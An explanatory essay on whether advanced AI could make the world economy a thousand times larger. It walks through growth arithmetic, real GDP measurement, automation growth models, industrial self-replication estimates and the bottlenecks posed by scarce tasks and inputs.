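# Whether AI could make the economy a thousand times larger, and what would limit it

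## What a thousandfold larger economy would mean

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much advanced AI could add to economic growth. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) collected forecasts for the coming decade that range from an extra 0.1 percent a year to an extra 30 percent. Hardly anyone would notice the difference at the low end, but an economy that grows by 30 percent a year reaches about 1,000 times its starting size in 26 years.

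Much of the debate takes its benchmark from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It examines whether gross world product, the world's total output, might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. Davidson called this "explosive growth". World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, so growth would be about ten times faster than usual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach such rates by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns that forecast into a scenario with 15 percent growth in 2027 and 30 percent every year after that. The world economy would then be 1,000 times its 2026 size by about 2053.

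Some people cite the figure because they doubt it. Timothy B. Lee opens Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* with the thousandfold claim, then says he is sceptical. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, worked through the same arithmetic to show how far such growth exceeds anything in the historical record.

### From growth rates to levels

If output grows at a rate g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size. Setting that equal to 1,000 and solving for t gives

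t = ln(1000) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(1000) is about 6.91. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings, since two multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 35.0 | 348.8 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 72.5 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 26.3 |
| 100 percent | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Rich economies now grow at about the rate in the top row. People in the AI industry have predicted all the other rates. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites predictions of 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, 30 percent or more from Aschenbrenner, and yearly doublings from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, according to *If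 AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025). Going from 2 percent to 2.1 percent would shorten the time to a thousandfold larger economy from 349 years to 332.

Moll and Imas, who think double-digit growth is unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, takes 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. Harford calculates that at 7 percent a year, people who have children at 30 could expect those children to grow up about eight times richer than they are. At 30 percent, the children would be about 2,600 times richer.

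Jones estimates that income per person in the United States is about 100 times the minimum a human being needs to survive. By Jones's reckoning, a thousandfold rise would therefore mean repeating all the productivity gains of human history "ten times over" in 25 years, a figure that comes from rounding the doubling time to two and a half years. The "ten times" compares a factor of 1,000 with a factor of 100. Counted in doublings instead, the difference is less dramatic, since a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings and a hundredfold rise takes between six and seven. However, the earlier doublings took all of history, while these would take a generation.

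Davidson replied by describing what the extra output might be. Average output per person worldwide is about $10,000 a year, so a thousandfold rise would make it $10 million. Some people may already consume on that scale, and Davidson thought AI could bring the average up towards them without much need for new kinds of infrastructure. This helps answer the objection that such growth is unimaginable, but it does less to show that the growth is achievable, because very rich people spend part of their money on land in sought-after places and on other people's time, and not everyone can have a large human household staff at once.

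### What real GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Tim Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the example of bread. The loaf is a final good because the buyer eats it. The flour is an intermediate good whose value is already in the price of the loaf, so counting both would count the flour twice. Much of what AI companies sell is also an intermediate input. When a bank pays for an AI system to answer its customers' questions, the payment raises GDP only to the extent that the bank's own services improve or expand.

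GDP counts both consumption, which is what households buy for their own use, and investment, which is mostly what firms buy to produce more later, such as machinery. (The rest is purchases by governments and foreigners, minus imports.) An economy of factories that build more factories could therefore grow very fast for a while without households consuming any more.

Nominal GDP values all this at the prices of the day. If every price doubles and nothing else happens, nominal GDP doubles and nobody has anything more. Real GDP takes the price changes out. For a single good this is easy, because one can count the loaves. For a whole economy, statisticians have to put loaves, haircuts and phone calls on one scale, and they do it by weighting each good by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption goods, and it carries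 over to GDP once investment goods and the other final purchases join the list:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, s₁ is that good's share of total spending, and the shares add up to one.

Suppose households spend 1 percent of their money on streamed music and 99 percent on everything else. Music grows by 50 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. Real growth is then 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.48 percent. Music grows 25 times as fast as everything else but raises total growth by only about half a percentage point. If households spent half their money on music, real growth would be 26 percent.

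The rule also shows what 30 percent growth would require. If half of spending goes to things that grow by 2 percent a year, the other half has to grow by 58 percent. If nine-tenths goes to the slow things, the remaining tenth has to grow by 282 percent while keeping its share of spending.

Keeping that share is hard, because fast-growing goods usually get cheaper. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass. Each costs $1 a unit, and people buy 3 units of each. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. The same change in quantities raises output by 200 percent at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but by only 36 percent at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

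Both answers are valid, so statisticians average them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the official American figures, multiplies the two growth factors together and takes the square root, a method called a Fisher index. In the worked example in BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a basket of apples and oranges grows by 20 percent at the first year's prices, by 6 percent at the second year's and by 12.7 percent on the official method. For the apples and brass, the same method gives about 102 percent. BEA repeats this for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results into a chain, so that the weights change with prices and spending.

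Each year's real GDP growth is an average of the growth in different goods, with weights that change from year to year. A thousandfold rise would mean that these yearly increases had compounded to a factor of 1,000. The numbers of loaves, houses and haircuts would each rise 1,000 times only if every good grew at the same rate.

### Substitution, tastes and copying

In the brass example, output of brass rose fivefold, but brass fell from half of all spending to a third. Whether a good's share of spending rises or falls as it gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people buy two goods for each 1 percent change in their relative price. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because a small price gap makes many shoppers switch. Cars and petrol have a low one, because cheap petrol is not much use to someone without a car.

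If the elasticity is below 1, the two goods are complements, and the one that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and the cheaper one's share grows. In the brass example, the elasticity is about 0.7. Had it been 2, the same tenfold price cut would have raised purchases of brass a hundredfold relative to apples, and people would have ended up spending ten times as much on brass as on apples. Further progress in brass-making would then have shown up almost in full in real GDP. The elasticity can also describe inputs, such as how readily a firm can use machines in place of workers.

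That calculation assumes that only prices affect how people divide their money, but their wealth affects it too. Economists call tastes homothetic when people split their budget in the same proportions however rich they are. A household with homothetic tastes that spends a tenth of its income on groceries at $30,000 a year would still spend a tenth on groceries at $3 million. Nobody thinks this is literally true, and Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Economists assume it anyway because, if everyone has the same homothetic tastes, more real consumption always means a bundle that people prefer, and the order in which goods become abundant doesn't change the total. The assumption matters little when incomes rise by a few percent, but it matters a great deal when they rise a thousandfold, and Trammell's case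 against GDP as a measure of prosperity starts from its failure.

A digital good consists of information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it exists. Trammell's example is the *Canterbury Tales*, which a reader can open for free in as many browser windows as they like. A video call with a doctor is also delivered online, but it is not a digital good in this sense because nobody can copy the doctor's time. Digital goods matter here because their quantity can rise a thousandfold with very little extra material. The share-weighted rule gives free goods no weight, though, because people spend nothing on them, so a billion more copies of the *Canterbury Tales* would add nothing to real GDP.

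### How high, how fast and how good

People who argue about AI and growth are often answering different questions, some about how large the economy could eventually become and others about how quickly it could get there. Josh You commented that the argument in Lee's Understanding AI article was about how high GDP could go and had little to do with the growth rate. Lee agreed, and said the claim was about a ceiling on average living standards. Moll and Imas, by contrast, limit their doubts to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

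An economy's maximum size and its growth rate can vary independently. An economy that could never exceed 50 times its present size could still grow at 30 percent a year for about 15 years, while growing a thousandfold at 2 percent a year would take three and a half centuries even with no ceiling. Public statements often don't make clear which is meant. Elon Musk told a G20 meeting of finance ministers and central bankers in 2026 that AI might enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, or some $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, as Yang reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. That could mean a one-time rise in output or explosive growth. A one-time rise of 25 percent, spread over a decade, would add a little over 2 percentage points to annual growth.

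A larger economy would not necessarily make people better off. Callen notes that GDP leaves out unpaid work and environmental damage, and does not show how a country's output is shared among its residents. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that AI could shift income so badly that welfare falls while the economy grows, and that welfare could rise while measured output shrinks if the gains are not counted. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), complains that economic studies of AI deal almost entirely with how much more people could produce, and rarely with what the extra output would be for.

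There are four main positions on whether a thousandfold economy is possible. The first is that full automation would make it possible, because once machines can do every task, including building more machines, the supply of workers no longer limits output. Jones represents the view that whatever stays scarce would limit total output, however cheap everything else became, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar argument. Lee thinks that consumers would run out of things they want more of. Trammell expects invention to keep supplying new things to want, but doubts that real GDP would then be a good guide to how much had changed. The disagreements are about how complete automation can be, how easily abundant goods can replace scarce ones, and whether growth needs human buyers. They are also about whether spending on digital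 goods would fall as they become cheap, whether digital output can keep growing while physical output stands still, and how many years any of this would take.

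## The case that full automation would deliver it

Many of the models economists use to explain ordinary growth produce explosive growth if the only change is that machines can do everything workers do. Without that change, firms in these models can already use part of their output to build more machines, but growth stays slow because they cannot build more workers. Most economists still expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

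### Why machines alone are not enough today

A common way to describe how an economy turns inputs into output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital, and economists usually put it at about one-third.

With that value, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by 26 percent. A thousand times as many machines would raise it only tenfold, and a thousandfold rise in output would take a billion times as many machines. Davidson illustrates these diminishing returns with laptops. The first ones handed out make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another.

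Machines also wear out. A thousand times as many machines need a thousand times as many replacements each year, and an economy with only ten times the output cannot supply them. Long before that point, replacing old machines uses up all the investment and the number of machines stops growing. In these models, lasting growth therefore comes from better technology or more workers.

### When machines can do the work

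Davidson imagines Google announcing tomorrow that it has robots able to do any human job for less money. L is then people plus robots, and firms can build robots. A second copy of every factory, with a second robot staff, would produce as much as the first, so doubling the capital now doubles the output. Once robots far outnumber people, the formula shrinks to

Y = AK

Economists call this the AK model. A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital, or, as Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put it, the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, the economy gains sAK of new capital and loses dK. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

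g = sA − d

The growth rate of capital does not depend on how much capital there already is, so growth does not slow down as machines accumulate. Output is the capital stock, K, multiplied by a constant, A, so it grows at the same rate as capital.

Suppose an automated economy has $100 trillion of capital, and each dollar of it produces 60 cents of output a year. Owners reinvest 60 percent of output, and 6 percent of capital wears out each year. In the first year the economy produces $60 trillion, of which households consume $24 trillion and owners invest $36 trillion in new machines. After $6 trillion of wear, the capital stock has grown by $30 trillion, or 30 percent. The next year output is $78 trillion and households consume $31.2 trillion. At that rate, output and consumption both reach 1,000 times their starting level after a little over 26 years, with no new technology.

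The result depends heavily on how much of their output owners reinvest. At 30 percent, the economy would grow 12 percent a year and take 61 years to become a thousand times larger. At 10 percent, new machines would only just replace old ones and the economy would not grow.

Robots need not match people exactly. Davidson notes that in many models it is enough for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above 1. Enough machinery, perhaps a very large amount, could then make up for the absence of any worker. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at 1 or below.

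To see whether AI workers would be cheap enough, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put prices into a similar model. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI at the time. With technology fixed, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. Using hardware prices and an estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put c at about $15,000. Owners would then need to save about 20 percent of output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. If an AI worker cost $150,000, they would have to save everything.

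That leaves room for a large error in the cost, but the actual error could be larger, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by up to a factor of 10,000. The $15,000 also covers only computing, not a robot body. The formula also assumes that far less than 30 percent of the equipment wears out each year, which is optimistic for computer chips that firms replace every few years.

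### When machines also do the research

Technology has stood still so far. To let it improve, economists add an idea production function, an equation for how fast research raises the level of technology:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ × A^(−φ)

I is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. In the long run, multiplying research effort by n multiplies the level of technology by n^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for λ/φ, taken from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about 25 percent.

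Suppose machines do both the production and the research, and the economy doubles its stock of them. Twice as many factories produce twice as much, and if the added research improves technology by 25 percent, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Output more than doubles because any number of factories can use the same idea without using it up, an effect economists call increasing returns. The larger output can then pay for more than twice as many machines, so the next round of growth is larger again.

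With constant returns, output grows by a fixed percentage each year, but with increasing returns that percentage rises as the economy grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the equations for increasing returns make output infinite on a particular date. Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range, and that this one would fail when the economy neared physical limits.

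The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, relies on the AK model, in which capital's exponent is exactly 1. The objection is fair for the simplest version, but Erdil and Besiroglu show that with automated research, growth accelerates whenever λ/φ and capital's exponent add up to more than 1. If λ/φ is 0.32, an exponent above 0.68 is enough, which means doubling all the machines would need to raise output by only about 60 percent.

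Davidson thinks something like this has happened before. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then a few hundred to reach 3 percent. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, birth rates in rich countries fell as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems could supply the ideas that those extra people would have had.

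The historical evidence for this account is mixed. In its favour, Davidson cites a study by Michael Kremer of five regions cut off from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But a model that David Roodman built on the same theory could not easily explain how suddenly growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and most papers on very long-run growth treat that rise as a one-off change. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain.

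Automating research without automating production would do less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with λ/φ at one-third, it would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Progress could still speed up sharply before growth settles at that rate. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, they estimate, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The ratio λ/φ varies by field. It may be about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, and if those fields determine the overall growth rate, automated research could produce explosive growth by itself. But research may depend on experiments that must be done one after another, or on data that only a larger economy would generate.

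*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), also assumes that machines can do every kind of work, but its model does not produce explosive growth. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which can stay the same size without holding back total output. In the model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. Output then grows in step with the economy's computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary jobs. If computing power also does the research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β at 3, growth of 30 percent a year in computing power would raise output by 40 percent a year.

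Growth does not accelerate in this model because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Davidson's account, a larger economy can pay for more AI systems, and the same loop would make Restrepo's economy accelerate too. Even without that loop, the model allows for very fast growth. By the figures Restrepo cites, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. But output might not match that pace, because Restrepo counts energy along with computing for physical work, and energy supply has grown far more slowly.

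| | What machines do | What drives growth | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Production and research | Output pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas | More than a one-in-three chance of explosive growth if robots can do every job |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks | The same loop, or cheap AI workers alone | About even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 |
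| Trammell and Korinek | Production, research or both | Machines that build machines | Much faster growth if production is automatic, uncertain if only research is; no odds given |
| Restrepo | All bottleneck work | Computing power, which grows for outside reasons | Output grows as fast as computing power, or somewhat faster |

### How fast an industrial economy could copy itself

The AK model treats capital as one substance, but a real economy needs machinery to make steel and steel to make machinery. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) accounts for this. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's, so the three analyses are less independent than they might look.

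Binder starts from US government input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how quickly they wear out. Binder then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything.

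Suppose an industry uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement parts for each dollar of yearly output, and needs 80 cents of capital to produce it. That leaves 45 cents for expansion, enough to grow the industry by 45/80, or 56 percent, in a year. Binder solves the same problem for all 398 industries at once. The resulting growth rate corresponds to A − d in the AK model, but it comes from data on real factories.

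Each industry also has to pay for robots and computing in place of its workers. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. Working almost round the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and earn back its price in about six weeks. The table adds the costs one at a time and shows how many years the economy would take to double.

| Costs included so far | Factories running as now | Factories running day and night |
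| --- | --- | --- |
| None, labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and installation delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of replacing labour makes little difference to the doubling time. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as assumed, it would lengthen to only 2.1 years with factories running as they do now. Consumption makes the largest difference. At the rates in the bottom row, the economy would take between 22 and 30 years to grow a thousandfold.

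However, the calculation is much better evidence about the first few doublings than about all ten. The table assumes that mines and wells will need twice as much capital for the same output. If they needed 20 times as much, the doubling time with factories running day and night would rise from 0.9 years to 4.2, before allowing for delays or consumption. Binder also finds that enlarging the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil, after which the economy would have to run on something else. But production methods would also improve, which would speed up growth. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that even without new technology, factories could stop paying for things only human staff need, such as offices, driver's cabs and lunches.

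These rates are for an economy that mainly makes what it needs to expand. Construction would rise from about 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent, so today's economy would need several years to change over. The rates also describe physical output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change too much.

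Binder holds technology fixed. Trammell asks how high A could go if technology kept improving, and uses biology to set a lower bound on that limit. An octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year, so machinery that copies itself that fast is physically possible. Robots might multiply even faster, since a long chain of specialised factories could make them, while an octopus egg has to build the whole animal by itself. At the octopus's rate, and with a plausible saving rate, the economy would grow a million or more times faster than it does today.

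This is a very loose estimate of the upper limit, and Trammell's own middle range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. Octopus hatchlings are tiny and need months of food to become adults, and in the wild almost all of them die. The example shows that nature can copy something complicated very quickly, but not that an economy could multiply the total mass of its machinery at anything like that speed. Trammell accepts that octopuses can only multiply like this with enough resources, but cites *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) for the view that robots might approach such rates before resources ran short.

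### What the argument takes for granted

All these estimates assume that owners keep reinvesting. Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. People invest so little partly because extra factories would have no staff, so investment should become more attractive once robots can run them. Trammell and Korinek show that the return on saving rises so steeply as machines become more productive that growth would stay ordinary only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if owners reinvested half of output. This calculation does not show whether owners would reinvest that much with no prospect of consuming the result.

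A second assumption is that people keep dividing their budgets in the same way. With these "homothetic" preferences, Trammell's growth rate for robots is also the growth rate of real GDP. If people shifted their spending towards things whose supply machines increased more slowly, such as services they value because a person provides them, GDP would grow more slowly than the stock of machines. GDP could grow faster than that stock if spending shifted the other way.

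Land and minerals are harder to multiply than machines. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. If it stayed at 5 percent, capital would have to grow only about 1,440-fold to raise output 1,000-fold. Steady technological progress of 1 percent a year would raise output by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third. But the resource share would stay at 5 percent only if other inputs could replace resources fairly easily. If they could not, it would rise towards 100 percent and resources would limit total output. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, since the world uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as it receives in sunlight, although a thousandfold rise in energy use could take that to nearly a fifth. Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed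 supply, which could be a natural resource or the human touch, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

The most demanding assumption is that machines can do every task that matters. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, machines can build more machines without help, but making consumer goods still takes people. If capital's exponent in making those goods is one-third, a thousandfold rise in capital raises consumption only tenfold. Binder argues that a few leftover tasks would not matter much, because workers freed from other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, and by then AI could probably do the rest. But by the same arithmetic, a thousandfold rise would require machines to do all but one task in a thousand.

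Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, answers that if some task is beyond AI and holds back output, the world does not yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can do everything any person can. That is true by definition, so the disagreement becomes whether and when such AI will exist. Trammell and Korinek expect it eventually, since rising wages would make even expensive robots worth building. But Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a chain limited by its weakest links, in which the last few tasks to be automated could matter more than all the earlier ones.

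## The case that scarce tasks and inputs would hold output down

Making almost anything takes many tasks, and doing more of one seldom makes up for doing too little of another. A company that could design a phone in an afternoon would still have to manufacture, ship and sell it. Such tasks are complements. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the ones that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea owes much to the economist Michael Kremer, who named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

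Jones's main example is computing. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer had in the 1970s, but the people who use it are not 100 million times as productive. It can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which one. Income per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year before computers and has grown at about the same rate since.

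### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow-growing productivity take up more of it.

Suppose households split their spending evenly between factory goods and haircuts. Factories raise their output by 10 percent a year, hairdressers give the same number of haircuts each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. In the first year the economy grows by 5 percent. After 24 years factories make ten times as many goods as at the start, but the goods have become so cheap that they take only 9 percent of spending, and growth has dropped below 1 percent. After 48 years factories make a hundred times as many goods, which take 1 percent of spending, and growth is 0.1 percent. By then real GDP has almost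 doubled, and it will stay below double its starting level even if factory output keeps growing.

The "cost" in "cost disease" comes from wages. Hairdressers' pay has to keep up with factory pay or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts get more expensive even though they haven't changed. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of coffee. Machines can already pour it, but in 2023 a Starbucks barista in Washington, DC earned about $17.47 an hour, while the average wage in India was $2 or $3.

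Coey (2025) warns against treating cost disease as a reason to expect little from AI, because growth can stagnate after living standards have already risen a great deal. In the haircut example, people end up twice as rich. How much richer people become depends on how much of the economy AI improves.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones turned Baumol's observation into a model of automation. Each newly automated task raises the share of output that machines produce, but machine-made output gets cheaper as machines accumulate, which lowers that share. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects balance. The economy approaches full automation, growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing ever fewer tasks. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".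 Faster automation could upset this balance, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to say which effect would be larger.

### How high output could go

The limit on output in such an economy has a simple formula. Divide everything people buy into two groups. The first, which takes a share a of spending today, consists of things AI could make without limit. The second stays in fixed supply. Measure both quantities, X₁ and X₂, and total output, Y, relative to today, so that all three start at 1. If the elasticity of substitution is a constant, σ (sigma), then

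Y^(−r) = a × X₁^(−r) + (1 − a) × X₂^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

When σ is below 1, r is positive, so X₁^(−r) is one divided by a growing number. As the first group becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to nothing. X₂ is still 1, which leaves Y^(−r) = 1 − a, or

Y = (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, r equals 1 and the sum works like the total travel time of a journey. If a trip takes nine hours by plane and then one hour by bus, even an instant flight would make the whole trip only ten times as fast.

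Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the formula to estimate how much GDP would rise if software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, became free and unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would see a one-time rise of 2 percent. At 0.3, the value they use for most of the paper, the rise would be 0.9 percent. They then suppose that AI does everything a remote worker can do with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. At 0.3, that would raise GDP by 19 percent (they print 18). According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones has also published a version in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by 19 percent. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2.

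The table shows how large the economy could become, as a multiple of today's output, and how much of today's spending would have to go to unlimited goods for output to rise a thousandfold.

| Elasticity | Software unlimited (2 percent) | Remote work unlimited (a third) | All but 5 percent unlimited | Share needed for a thousandfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 99.99999 percent |
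| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 | 99.9 percent |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 160,000 | 82.2 percent |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | Any share |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, nothing is essential, so an unlimited supply of software alone would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti therefore think a value below 1 is more natural.

These ceilings rise if the scarce goods become more plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5 and nine-tenths of spending on unlimited goods, the ceiling is ten times today's output. A thousandfold rise would therefore also need a hundred times as much of the scarce goods.

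The formula also assumes that workers don't change jobs, although people replaced by machines can take up other work. If the office workers in the remote-work example all moved to the remaining physical jobs and did them equally well, GDP would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. If people start out doing every task, each remaining task would get 1/(1 − a) times as many workers, and the ceiling would become (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ)). A thousandfold rise would then require machines to do 99.2 percent of the work at an elasticity of 0.3, 96.8 percent at 0.5 and 74.9 percent at 0.8. At an elasticity of zero the figure is 99.9 percent, which is the "all but one task in a thousand" that follows from Binder's arithmetic.

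### What seventy years of automation show

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They use official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They try to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machinery do not account for. In private business, this productivity growth averaged 1.2 percent a year.

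In their model, a firm hands a task to machines at the moment machines become the cheaper option. At that moment machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. Without a computer, Jones and Tonetti remark, a college graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one from 1950. They write this as

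productivity growth = b + k × (m − h)

Here m and h are the yearly rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, k is capital's share of income, and b is h plus the yearly rate of any other improvement that lifts all tasks together.

To calculate b, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks, which no statistics agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity. Once Jones and Tonetti subtract that effect, b is at most −0.1 percent a year, so all the growth must have come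 from the second term. With capital's share at 0.35, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry they studied.

They also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. For the four industries with data from 1987, the loss would have been between 20 and 57 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

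The weakest step is the use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate were half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti presented slides with an elasticity of 0.5, and a week later they released a paper with similar results. By the end of March they had lowered the elasticity to 0.3.

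| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people in private business | 6.2 points a year | 3.6 points a year |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134 percent | 87 percent |
| Extra output by 2060 if past patterns continue | 19 percent | 13 percent |

(A loss above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen.) The change in the machines' lead comes entirely from the new elasticity, because the March paper still gives 6.2 points at an elasticity of 0.5.

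In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In March they added a faster scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In newer projections that Charles Jones showed in May, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about one of Jones's talks, dates that figure to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2.

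Long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on whether machines ever take over every task, so they tried three possibilities. If machines do, growth becomes explosive, and in the fast scenario this happens before 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Putting the March figures into the model's equations implies that automation would by then have made people about 18 times richer than today. In the third case, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Even the slow scenario then heads towards growth of 19 percent a year, a rate that would bring a thousandfold rise in 40 years, but reaching that rate takes a very long time.

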